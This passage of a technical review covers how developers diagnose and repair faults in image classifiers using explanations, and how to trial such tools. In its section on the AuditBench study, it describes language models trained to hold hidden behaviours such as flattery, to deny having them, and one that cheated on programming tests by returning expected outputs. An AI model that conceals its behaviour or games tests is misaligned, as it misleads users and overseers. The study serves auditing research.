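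People without the hint gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with any explanation and 4 with none, a statistically significant difference. The influential training images also lowered the rating of the normal model, so they seem to have made people more cautious in general. Heat maps and concept scores lowered the median only for the faulty model, which is weak evidence that they help people notice a fault. However, people might still deploy a model with a rating of 3.

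The success of concept scores also depends on a big hint about which concept to test. The method can only score a concept that someone has already chosen, and choosing the right one is much of the diagnosis.

It is also easier for an explanation to beat no explanation than to beat a good set of examples. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked 240 people to identify which attributes a model used, on generated images for which the researchers knew the answer. Their baseline, which let people compare various images and the model's predictions for them, beat the concept-based explanations. Counterfactual images did about as well as the baseline overall and helped people identify some attributes more accurately. For a developer, this suggests showing the edited photographs alongside any ranking of concepts.

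### Starting from a known error

Adebayo and colleagues' participants had to judge a whole model without a particular mistake to explain. A developer with a misclassified image starts with much more information. Suppose a faulty model has learned that a tag means "pre-puberty" and gives that label to a tagged X-ray of an adult's hand. The image contains the signal, which is the tag, and the wrong label is the class tied to it. Adebayo and colleagues recommend both conditions for checking a suspected signal with a heat map, and the developer has met them without suspecting the tag.

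The opposite error is harder to find. If the model misclassifies a child's hand because the tag is missing, looking at that image won't reveal the tag. A method that only deletes concepts will miss it too, as with the husky's missing collar.

In both cases, the error doesn't reveal which concept caused it, and a general library of objects and textures probably won't include a hospital's tag. The results of Adebayo and colleagues therefore apply almost fully to causes that nobody has thought of, but less to the choice of image and class.

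Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, studied people who did start from known errors. Eight machine learning researchers and engineers examined mistakes by CLIP, with the true label beside each image. In one task, text written on the picture overrode what it showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman moved the predicted job towards a lower-status one. The participants first saw a ranking of the network's internal components, with descriptions and example images, and later got a slider for each component:

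new activation = old activation × (1 + m), with m between −1 and 1

Setting m to −1 switches the component off, and setting it to 1 doubles it. Seven of the eight participants recognised the problem with the text, and all eight recognised the gender bias. All eight corrected the predictions in both tasks.

One participant corrected the text error on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or identifying the component responsible. Another corrected the gender error without identifying its component. A corrected prediction therefore doesn't by itself show that a person understood the fault, and a study that counted only corrections would have recorded both participants as successful.

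The sliders changed what people based their trust on. Before using them, the two participants who expressed strong trust said the explanations were consistent with what they saw. Afterwards, six of the eight pointed to how the model had responded to their changes. This is a better basis for trust, although only one participant correctly understood what the slider did. Some thought it adjusted the network's weights, which could lead a developer to believe they had repaired the model when they had changed only one prediction.

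The high success rate is weak evidence that people can find difficult faults, because anyone could see the text on the picture. One participant asked for a case that they "genuinely could not figure out". The study had no control group, and participants always got the sliders second, after they had had time to study the images. Seven participants mainly switched off suspicious components, perhaps because the tool ranked components by their contribution to the wrong label. Only two tried strengthening the evidence for the right label.

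### How practitioners combine explanations

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) planted less obvious faults by training a classifier for ten bird species on skewed photographs. For example, every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and the pine grosbeaks were red males, although the females are yellow. Eighteen practitioners then each spent an hour with a tool that offered heat maps, lists of the features the model used, a search function and notes on what an expert would look for.

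Two-thirds of the participants identified bugs. Participants found an average of 3.5 bugs with suitable corrections, and the most successful found seven. Those with experience in computer vision generally did better, while some beginners did not know where to start. But three experienced participants found fewer than two bugs because they approached debugging in ways the tool did not support.

The study had no group working without explanations, and after letting participants explore, the researchers directed them all to four specific failures, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure how much the explanations helped. The study is more informative about how people used them.

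Participants often formed a hypothesis from one kind of explanation and checked it with another. For example, the lists showed that the model relied on red to recognise pine grosbeaks, but not why it had given that label to an American goldfinch, which is yellow. The heat map and the photograph showed that the brightness of the picture had made part of the bird look red. The lists could not have revealed this alone because they did not include brightness as a feature.

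The same materials also misled people. Some assumed that any feature the heat map marked was good if the model had classified the bird correctly and bad if it had not. Some formed a hypothesis from very few images and proposed a correction without checking it. One participant decided early that the model relied too much on colour, took the other species they looked at as confirmation, and stopped searching for other bugs.

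Participants also rarely thought to look for faults behind correct predictions. The model recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them, and the test photographs contained water too, so this fault produced no errors. Most people who noticed such problems did so by accident or after the researchers prompted them. A method that begins with a misclassified image also misses faults that produce no errors.

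The hardest case was the one closest to diagnosing a single error. The model had mistaken one lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker, and only two participants, both experienced, proposed a plausible cause. The others said they needed more examples of the same mistake to compare. A tool that changed concepts in that one photograph might have helped, but Balayn and colleagues' search function only retrieved existing images with or without a feature.

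Two later studies suggest how people would use such a tool. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) gave 24 people mock-ups that let them edit six parts of a bird and see how the prediction and its explanation changed. In 61 of 72 trials, participants usually changed one part at a time and restored it before trying the next, much as the one-at-a-time methods do. Half of the participants found the editing overwhelming, partly because six parts with two options each allow 64 birds. Participants did not rate their understanding of the model significantly higher with editing than with a fixed explanation, and their tasks did not require them to find a fault in the model.

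*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested debugging, but with programs that learn to act by trial and error rather than with classifiers. Participants who could request video clips of particular behaviour did better than those who watched a fixed summary. Six of the eight who made such requests revised their hypotheses after seeing the clips. Being able to test an idea and abandon it may matter more than the form of the first explanation.

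### From one error to a group

A developer who learns why a model failed on one photograph usually also wants to know which others it might fail on. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* using error slices, which are groups of similar images on which a model makes many errors. They found the slices with two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot. The model's task was to detect objects such as giraffes, trains and broccoli in everyday photographs.

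Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images. For each group, they described in words the kind of image on which they thought the model did badly, producing 180 hypotheses in total. Some groups were random selections of errors, which served as a baseline. The researchers then looked for new images that fitted each description and measured

gap = accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on images that fit the description

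They counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They could find at least 15 suitable images for 136 of the hypotheses. Among these, 73% of the hypotheses for Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

These algorithms can help, but even with the better one, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong. Chance must also have decided some of the individual verdicts, because with 15 images, a measured gap of 20 points typically has a standard error of about 14 points.

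Descriptions that fitted their group of images well were no more likely to be correct than descriptions in general. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two algorithms' groups. This can happen because of how the algorithms choose images. Suppose a model detects 70% of all giraffes and also 70% of giraffes behind fences. In 100 photographs of giraffes behind fences, it misses 30. An algorithm that groups similar errors may collect 18 of these misses and two of the successes. All 20 images fit "giraffe behind a fence", and the model's accuracy on them is 10%, even though fences make no difference to how well it detects giraffes.

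People also disagreed about what they saw. Three participants described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups. For 30%, all three descriptions differed.

A single diagnosed error is an even more selective sample, since the model's accuracy on it is zero by definition. "Huskies in snow", "dogs in snow" and "animals on pale ground" all fit the husky photograph. An intervention shows that the snow changed this prediction, which a group of errors alone can't do. But it doesn't show which of the three descriptions picks out images on which the model does badly.

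The model might mislabel no other huskies in snow, even if snow has the same effect in every image. In section one, the snow lowered the log-odds of "husky" from 1.0 to −2.0. If most other huskies in snow have log-odds of 5.0 without it, the snow lowers these to 2.0 and the model still labels them correctly. Conversely, the model may do badly on huskies in snow without snow being the cause, for example because people tend to photograph them from far away.

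To extend a diagnosis, a developer therefore needs to measure the model's accuracy on a sample of all huskies in snow, including those it gets right, and the effect of removing the snow from photographs in that sample. For the first measurement, *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) offers a tool designed to retrieve every input that fits a description, not only those the model gets wrong. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds a check by scoring how strongly each input fits the description and testing whether errors rise with the score. If snow is the problem, the model should do worse on a husky in deep snow than on one in a light dusting.

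Tools can make these checks part of the search. One design requirement in *VISLIX* (2025) is that experts should be able to define a group themselves and see how the model performs on it. Johnson and colleagues suggest also showing people counter-evidence, such as huskies in snow that the model labels correctly. This would have been useful to Balayn and colleagues' participant who kept finding support for the colour hypothesis.

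The sample must also be large enough. With 100 photographs of huskies in snow and 100 of other huskies, the standard error of a 20-point gap falls to about 7 points. For an error as rare as the misclassified goldfinch, a developer may have to collect or create more examples. Until then, the diagnosis applies only to that one picture.

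## Repairing the model after the diagnosis

Suppose a developer has found that snow made the model mistake a husky for a wolf, and that it causes the same mistake with other huskies. The developer can alter images before the model classifies them, train the model on the kinds of images its training data lacked, retrain it to stop using snow, or edit its weights directly. These repairs suit different faults, and the wrong one can make the model worse even when the diagnosis is correct.

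### Matching the repair to the fault

Changing the input works well when a property varies between places, has no bearing on the label and is easy to standardise, such as the colours of the pathologist's slides in section one. The weights stay the same, so the developer can undo the repair at once. However, the developer has to change every input, because nobody knows in advance which predictions will be wrong. Erasing the snow from every photograph, for example, would be slow and would introduce editing errors.

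Developers with access to the activations can edit them instead, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) rewrites CLIP's activations for an image as a weighted sum of concepts. It sets the coefficients of spurious concepts, such as those that reflect where a wildlife camera stood, to zero and classifies the image from what remains. Correcting a bottleneck model's concepts by hand also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it repairs only one prediction at a time.

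New training examples are a good fix when the training set has few or no examples of some combination, such as huskies in snow, or when the model misidentifies a concept, as with the model that classified pale sand as snow. If the training set contains a few huskies in snow, giving them more weight may be enough, but if it contains none, the developer has to collect or generate some.

Removing a concept and retraining the model is suitable when the concept, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, should never affect the label. This works only if the model can learn to predict the label without that concept.

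Weight editing suits narrow faults in models that are expensive to retrain, such as one outdated fact in a language model. It can also work when part of a network has a clear role. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) splits CLIP's attention heads, the units that combine information from different parts of the image, into smaller components and matches each to concepts. Switching off the components related to backgrounds raised CLIP's overall and worst-group accuracy at telling water birds from land birds in Waterbirds, a dataset that puts some birds on the wrong background. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately, such as water birds on land.

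### Removing a concept is rarely enough

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) tested removal on two kinds of bottleneck model. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 visual patterns, which it shows to users as patches of training images. Post-hoc CBM uses roughly 10 to 30 named concepts. The models classified birds in the Waterbirds dataset, where the shortcut was the background, and photographs of cats and dogs, where the shortcut was whether the scene was indoors or outdoors.

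Six computer science graduate students chose the concepts to remove. Each student reviewed all four combinations of model and dataset and marked the concepts that seemed spurious. Their instructions explained shortcut learning with the example of wolves and snow, a kind of hint that made a big difference in the study by Adebayo and colleagues. Pairs of students who saw the same PIP-Net model agreed on 98% of concepts for birds and 82% for cats and dogs. For Post-hoc CBM, the figures were 51% and 45%.

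The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. CBDebug, the researchers' own method, removes the concepts and then retrains the model on adjusted data.

| Repair | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.3 / 71.9 | 80.9 / 52.4 | 63.5 / 25.8 | 92.9 / 84.5 |
| Removal only | 92.6 / 74.4 | 81.4 / 55.0 | 61.2 / 13.9 | 89.0 / 73.9 |
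| Removal, then ordinary retraining | 92.4 / 72.5 | 81.2 / 53.3 | 66.9 / 33.2 | 93.1 / 84.4 |
| CBDebug | 93.7 / 79.4 | 82.3 / 57.3 | 73.6 / 51.9 | 93.4 / 89.3 |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and harmed Post-hoc CBM, probably because a model with so few concepts had little else to rely on. Ordinary retraining didn't solve the problem, because the shortcut still worked on the training data. After the students removed "forest" and "tree", one retrained bird model started using "bamboo" to recognise land birds. A model that had used "bookcase" as a sign of a cat switched to "bedroom".

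CBDebug therefore changes the data too. It scores every training image for the removed concepts, then makes a second copy of the dataset with the labels shuffled, so that they no longer have any link to the backgrounds. A small classifier learns to tell real pairs of scores and labels from shuffled ones, and each training image gets the weight

weight = η / (1 − η)

where η is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the pair comes from the shuffled copy. A water bird on water looks typical of the real data and gets a low weight, while a water bird on land gets a high one.

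The bird training set has 1,057 water birds on water and 56 on land. One student's choices gave these groups average weights of 0.6 and 7.1, which raises the effective share of water birds that are on land from 5% to 39%. The effective share of land birds that are on water rises only from 5% to 12%, so the background still predicts the label, though less well. To weaken the link further, CBDebug also blends pictures of the removed concepts into training images, mainly those with low weights.

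Enouen and Galhotra did not test removing random concepts, but they compared CBDebug on PIP-Net with two methods that need no diagnosis. These methods use the course of training to guess which images go against a shortcut. The better one, Learning from Failure, reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.4% on birds and 56.0% on cats and dogs. CBDebug scored 4.0 points higher on birds but only 1.3 points higher on cats and dogs, where its results had a standard deviation of 3.1 between sessions.

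An earlier method, ProtoPDebug, penalises PIP-Net for responding to the concepts that users mark. It left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 71.6% and 52.4%. So the success of a repair depends on more than the quality of the diagnosis.

The diagnosis was also fairly easy, because anyone who knows that the task is to classify birds can see that "beach" is not part of a bird. When GPT-3.5 marked Post-hoc CBM's concepts from their names alone, CBDebug reached 58.3% on the worst group of birds and 87.5% on the worst group of cats and dogs, about as well as it did with the students' choices.

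### Supplying the missing examples

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer et al., 2025) presents CFKD, a method that repairs a model without anyone having to name the shortcut. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners.) CFKD makes a small, realistic change to a training image that flips the model's prediction. A teacher then judges whether the change affected the property that defines the class. If adding make-up to a dark-haired person changes the prediction to "blond", the teacher rejects the change, and the edited image is added to the training set with its original label. The model is then retrained on the larger set, and the process repeats.

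CFKD was tested on five tasks, with the shortcut created or strengthened in the first four and the last left unchanged. The accuracies below are averages over the four combinations of class and shortcut. The "undirected" column shows the effect of adding images that a generative model varied without regard to the classifier's weaknesses.

| Task | Shortcut | Before | Undirected | CFKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
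| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 54.9% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital | 55.3% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Follicle size | 65.9% | 65.9% | 83.9% |

These are large improvements, and the undirected images show that extra data alone does not explain them. However, Bender and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy, which can be much lower than the average over groups. For example, three groups at 90% and one at 46% average 79%.

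The teacher in most of these experiments was a second network, trained on data without the artificial shortcut. A developer who had such a network could use it instead of the faulty one. Only the task with squares also used human teachers, who improved the model, but less than the network did. The results therefore show what the repair can achieve with nearly perfect feedback, and a developer can expect a smaller improvement.

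Bender and colleagues also tried a teacher that accepted or rejected changes at random, which reduced the model to guessing. They conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge. But random feedback puts wrong labels into the training set, which would harm almost any model. A more informative test would be to add correctly labelled images in which a randomly chosen property had changed.

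The repair also depends on the image generator. With an older generator, accuracy on the tissue images fell from 55.3% to 48.4%. On the same images, a method with perfect labels for the shortcut reached 81.3%, slightly better than CFKD, so knowing the shortcut still helps somewhat. The main advantage of generated images is that they work even when the shortcut matches the label in every training image, which makes reweighting impossible.

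Chai, Qi and colleagues, in *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment* (AAAI 2026), started with natural errors made by a classifier of 12 kinds of indoor scene. In their example, the model labels an art studio "museum" because of a leather bag. Crowdworkers looked at 240 images with heat maps and wrote down what had misled the model and what it should have used. For the art studio, the concept it should have used was a camera, so an image generator made pictures of art studios containing cameras. The researchers kept the pictures that were hardest for the model to classify and that least resembled the misleading concepts, and retrained the model with them.

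Using the workers' concepts to add 1,500 images raised accuracy from 86.75% to 89.92%, the best result among the four quantities tested. Adding 1,500 randomly selected images gave 85.72%, and the best method that didn't use the workers' concepts gave 88.08%. The paper doesn't report worst-group accuracy.

It is less clear that the workers' diagnoses caused the gain. When GPT-4 listed typical concepts for each scene without seeing any errors, images based on its lists gave 87.42%. The workers' concepts gave about the same result without the final selection of images (reported as 86.44% in one place in the paper and 87.58% in another). The selection step was therefore essential, and it selects for uncertainty as well as distance from the misleading concepts. Chai and colleagues do not test these two criteria separately, so the uncertainty score might account for most of the improvement.

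### A repair guided by random concepts

*Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, ICCV 2025) includes the control that the other three studies lack. It applies a method called CBM-HNMU to ordinary image classifiers. The method starts with classes that a network often confuses, such as similar flowers, and trains a small concept bottleneck model to imitate the network on those classes. For each class, it then finds the concepts that most lower the score of the right label or raise the score of a wrong one, and sets their weights in the small model to zero. Finally, it trains the original network to match the edited model on the confused classes and the network's own earlier predictions on all the others.

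In one case, a network mistook a sword lily for a bougainvillea. The method removed the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower", which the two classes seemed to share, and the network then classified the flower correctly. No person chose the concepts, and the researchers did not deliberately introduce any faults.

The table shows overall accuracy in per cent for the two networks on which they also removed random concepts. They report no worst-group accuracy.

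| Network | Images | Before | Chosen concepts | Random concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NFResNet50 | Flowers | 94.28 | 95.36 | 94.72 |
| NFResNet50 | Birds | 62.41 | 62.67 | 62.51 |
| NFResNet50 | Aircraft | 64.63 | 64.94 | 64.75 |
| ViT-Small | Flowers | 97.24 | 98.20 | 97.81 |
| ViT-Small | Birds | 74.75 | 75.39 | 75.23 |
| ViT-Small | Aircraft | 69.88 | 70.94 | 69.97 |

Removing random concepts improved every model, but removing the chosen concepts did better every time. The average gain was 0.30 points with random concepts and 0.72 with the chosen ones, so about 40% of the improvement did not depend on the diagnosis. One possible reason is that the last step trains the network on validation images it had not previously trained on. Running that step without removing any concept would show how much the extra training contributes.

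The gains are also small. The largest, from 80.92% to 83.56%, was on everyday objects, for which the researchers report no test with random concepts.

### Why the largest cause may be the wrong place to repair

The concept with the largest effect on an error may not be the best one to change, because its effect describes the current model and a repair changes that model. In section one, deleting the snow term corrected the husky but made the model call a wolf in snow a husky. The developer could instead keep the snow term and teach the model that huskies have curled tails, which adds a term of +4.0 for a curled tail. The log-odds for the husky in snow would then rise from −2.0 to 2.0, which corrects the label, while the straight-tailed wolf would stay at −2.0. This repair is better than deleting the snow term, even though snow was the largest cause of the error and tail shape had no effect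 on it. The model would still fail on a husky in snow whose tail was out of sight, so the developer might eventually reduce the weight on snow too.

Researchers have studied this question most closely for facts in language models, where the issue is which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses causal tracing, which measures how much each part of a network contributes to an answer. For example, a model might complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and record how much of the probability returns.

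Researchers compared tracing results for 652 facts known to the language model GPT-J with attempts to replace each fact with a false one by editing a single layer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. At layer 6, the usual choice for this kind of edit, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

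The edits achieved over 96% of the possible change on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. The finding is therefore more that an edit can succeed in almost any layer than that tracing picks bad ones. Editing a layer can probably insert a new answer whether or not that layer helped to produce the old one.

Wang and Veitch (*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, 2025) found the same for a broader behaviour, answering questions truthfully. Simple edits to 16 attention heads that seemed to encode truthfulness worked much better than the same edits to 16 random heads. But when the researchers optimised the edits, 16 random heads often did just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five each matched the result of training all the heads. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis was correct.

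In some cases, though, the location of an edit does matter. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, confirmed that editing parts of a network chosen by their effect on the output was often no better than updating the whole network. They then looked for the layers where a model retrieves a fact, as opposed to those that turn it into an answer. When they edited the sport that models associated with various athletes, edits to the retrieval layers carried over to multiple-choice questions better than the other edits did, by more than 40 percentage points. These edits also lasted better. After they retrained the models on half of the original facts, up to 63% of the other half came back in models edited at locations chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20% in those edited at the retrieval layers.

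How well tracing predicts the best place to edit also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the correlation across layers was 0.98 for one model and 0.33 for another. These studies concern facts in language models, so they do not show how often the problem arises with concepts in images. But they are a good reason to test several repairs instead of assuming that the concept with the largest effect is the one to change.

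### What else a repair changes

A concept that caused one error may be useful on other inputs, as snow was for the wolf. Removing it can also damage related concepts, because their vectors overlap. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in a hair-colour classifier. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the training photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and often added a white box to the timestamped photographs. To repair the model, they subtracted the "timestamp" vector from its activations at run time. This raised accuracy slightly when every test photograph had a timestamp, but lowered it sharply on clean photographs.

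The researchers attribute the fall to the overlap between vectors, so they refitted all the vectors together with an added penalty:

penalty = ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is a concept vector, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when every vector has length one and is at right angles to all the others. With the new timestamp vector, the repaired model did well on both sets of photographs, but some of the vectors became worse at detecting their concepts, especially "young". A vector at right angles to the others may still not match how its concept changes the activations, so the result on clean photographs is better evidence than the angles.

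Even a successful repair can make a model less accurate overall. In Enouen and Galhotra's tests on hair colour, with GPT-3.5 choosing the concepts, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. That trade is worth making if the model must work for everyone, but not if the rare group hardly ever appears and its errors do little harm. Enouen and Galhotra note that an expert may choose to keep a spurious concept that will work well in practice.

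A developer can look for such damage by running the original and repaired models on the same labelled images, including many that the original got right, and counting the errors the repair fixed and introduced. It also makes sense to start with repairs that are easy to undo. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which studies failures of language-model agents, found no easy measurement that predicted whether editing selected parts of a model would work better than ordinary training. It proposes first removing parts of the software around the model, then changing the prompt, then adjusting activations at run time, and editing weights only if those fail.

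## What a trial of usefulness would have to measure

The claim behind these tools is that developers who have such a tool repair failures better than equally able developers who don't. Neither the user studies nor the repair experiments tested this claim. Adebayo and colleagues asked people whether they would deploy a model. Enouen and Galhotra repaired models with concepts that students had marked, but had no group of students working without concepts. To test the claim, researchers would have to randomly assign developers to work with or without the tool, have them all try to repair the same faulty models, and compare the results.

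### Explanations as information for a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, treat an explanation as information that has value only if it improves a decision. They describe any such decision with four terms, and one of their examples is a developer debugging a model:

- The state is what the developer doesn't know, which here is the true labels of the images in a new test set.
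- The action is the debugged model that the developer produces.
- The utility is that model's accuracy on the new images.
- The signal is what the developer sees before acting, which includes the images, the original model's predictions and any explanations of them.

The value of an explanation to its users is then a difference between two averages:

value = average utility with the explanation − average utility without it

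Guo and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because they could already work out everything the explanation contains. Real developers can't work out in their heads how a network would respond to a photograph if the snow were removed. An explanation's value therefore depends on what its users can't do alone, and researchers have to measure that value with those users.

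Part of an explanation's measured benefit may be unrelated to its content. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that had influenced a model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals overlap (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10), so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the real highlights were better. Researchers who had compared real highlights only with no highlights would have credited the explanation with all 10 points.

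Explanations may also have little room to improve people's accuracy. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations offered almost no information beyond what they had already used, and changed their accuracy by between −2 and 1 points. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations to measure how much room there is for improvement.

### Tools that work alone but don't help an investigator

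*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools help someone find a hidden fault. The researchers trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or expressing scepticism about AI regulation, and to avoid admitting it. The investigator was an agent, a language model that works through a task on its own by calling tools. It could always chat with the faulty model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

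| Extra tool | Success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts written by the agent | about 35% |
| Text completion, with prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of earlier automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues had also tested the tools alone, by giving their output to a language model and asking it to guess the behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test did not help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

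One reason is that the agent often ignored its tools. Text completion, for example, makes a model continue raw text instead of replying in a chat. The agent never used it in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The success rate rose to 58.0% when a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. The technique was the same, so the improvement came from how it was provided to the agent.

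With tools, the agent also made less use of approaches that worked. It identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with the summaries of test conversations, because it relied on the summaries and questioned the model much less. The summaries did help it find another behaviour, agreeing with users who were wrong, in 41 runs instead of 17.

In other cases the agent had good evidence but didn't use it well. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. A tool that reads the model's activations picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A developer could make the same mistake with a list headed by "bedclothes", by looking for problems with fabric instead of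 noticing that every dog in the training set was on a bed.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (*Pando*, 2026) studied how much tools add to ordinary examples of a model's behaviour. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by rules that used one to four of ten listed facts. Another language model saw ten of a trained model's decisions and inferred a rule, which a further model used to predict the remaining decisions. In some conditions, the model inferring the rule also saw the output of one tool.

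When the models had no training in explaining themselves, the ten examples alone led to 75.0% accuracy. The best tool, which estimates how much each fact affects the output, raised this to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a method that translates intermediate activations into words did not reliably improve accuracy.

The best tool was much more helpful for identifying which facts mattered. It raised the score from 61.6 to 78.4 on a 100-point scale that penalises both missed facts and wrongly named ones. But someone can know that a car's horsepower matters without knowing how much is enough, so better identification improved the predictions only slightly. Naming the right concept may likewise help only slightly with repairs, since the developer still has to work out how to change the model.

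The tool's advantage also shrank with more examples, from about 10 points with three to 4.7 with ten. This suggests that a developer might get some of the information in a diagnosis from a few more photographs of the same mistake.

Both studies give good reason to test a diagnosis tool together with its users, and to give people without the tool the same examples. However, both concern language models, and the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* are very different from a misclassified photo of a husky.

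### Scoring a repair

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes EvalXRL, a benchmark built around repairing programs that learn to act by trial and error. It is only a design so far and has no results.

The researchers would plant a fault in each program. In one example, a program collects treasure on a six-by-six grid, and the fault makes it undervalue distant rewards, so it settles for small treasures nearby. A coding agent, which can read, write and run code, would then take the developer's role. It would have the faulty program, its source code and one explanation method, which it could use repeatedly within a budget. One control condition would give the agent no explanation method, and the other would give it a plain description of the fault.

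The score is the share of the lost performance that the repair wins back:

repair score = (performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance when sound − performance when broken)

The same formula works for a classifier. Suppose a model is 90% accurate when sound and 70% accurate with a planted fault. A developer repairs it to 80% with the tool, and another repairs it to 78% without it. They recover 10 and 8 of the 20 lost points, so their scores are 0.5 and 0.4. Rachum and colleagues call the difference, here 0.1, the method's lift. Without the subtraction, we would credit the tool with the 8 points that a developer can recover without it.

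The main version of the score is clipped, so negative values become zero and values above one become one. Clipping can favour a tool that makes results more erratic. If half the developers using a tool score 0.4 and the other half damage the model and score −0.4, the average is zero, but clipping raises it to 0.2. Rachum and colleagues plan to report the unclipped score too, because they expect some explanations to make repairs worse. The unclipped score seems the better main measure for any trial.

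The score also becomes unreliable when a fault affects few images. If the sound model is 90% accurate overall and the faulty one 89%, classifying five more images correctly in a test set of 1,000 changes the score by 0.5. Measuring accuracy only on the affected images, such as huskies in snow, avoids this problem. On those images, the sound model might be 85% accurate and the faulty one 25%, so five more correct classifications out of 1,000 would change the score by less than 0.01.

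Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, already used this formula to score coding agents that repair neural networks without an explanation tool. Most repairs either worked almost completely or recovered little. Among 798 average results, one for each combination of model and problem, 78 recovered at least 95% of the lost performance and only 34 recovered between 60% and 95%. An average of 0.5 could therefore mean that half the repairs succeeded and half failed, so a trial should also report the share of successful repairs. Faro and colleagues set the threshold for success at 75%.

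### A trial for single-error diagnosis

In the simplest trial, one group gets the diagnosis and the other doesn't. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) uses this design for ordinary software, running each of five repair agents on the same benchmark with and without a diagnosis and changing nothing else. The same design would show whether a concept diagnosis helps, but not why, so a fuller trial needs five groups.

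| Group | What participants receive | What comparing it with the tool group tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tool | The model, its code and data, and its accuracy on each class | Whether developers would have done as well anyway |
| Error images | The same, plus the misclassified photograph and other examples of the mistake | Whether looking at the right photographs is enough |
| Random concept | The error images, plus a randomly chosen concept presented as a diagnosis | Whether any suggestion would have helped |
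| Tool | The error images, plus the tool's diagnosis | – |
| True cause | The error images, plus the real cause presented as a diagnosis | Whether wrong or unclear diagnoses are holding the tool back |

Suppose 40% of participants succeed with no tool, 50% with the error images, 52% with a random concept, 60% with the tool and 75% with the true cause. The tool group does 20 points better than the group with no tool, but a random concept gives 12 of those points, so only 8 depend on what the diagnosis contains. A random concept could help by making people look harder, or by prompting them to retrain a model that any retraining would improve, as in the section eight experiment, where removing random concepts produced about 40% of the gain.

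The random concept has to sound as plausible as a real diagnosis, or participants will ignore it. Researchers could use concepts that the tool named for unrelated models. If participants can query the tool repeatedly, the group given random concepts also needs a version it can query, such as one that measures real effects but shuffles the concepts' names.

It makes sense to run the "error images" and "true cause" groups first. If knowing the true cause doesn't help people repair a fault, a more accurate diagnosis won't help either. The researchers can then choose other faults before recruiting the remaining groups.

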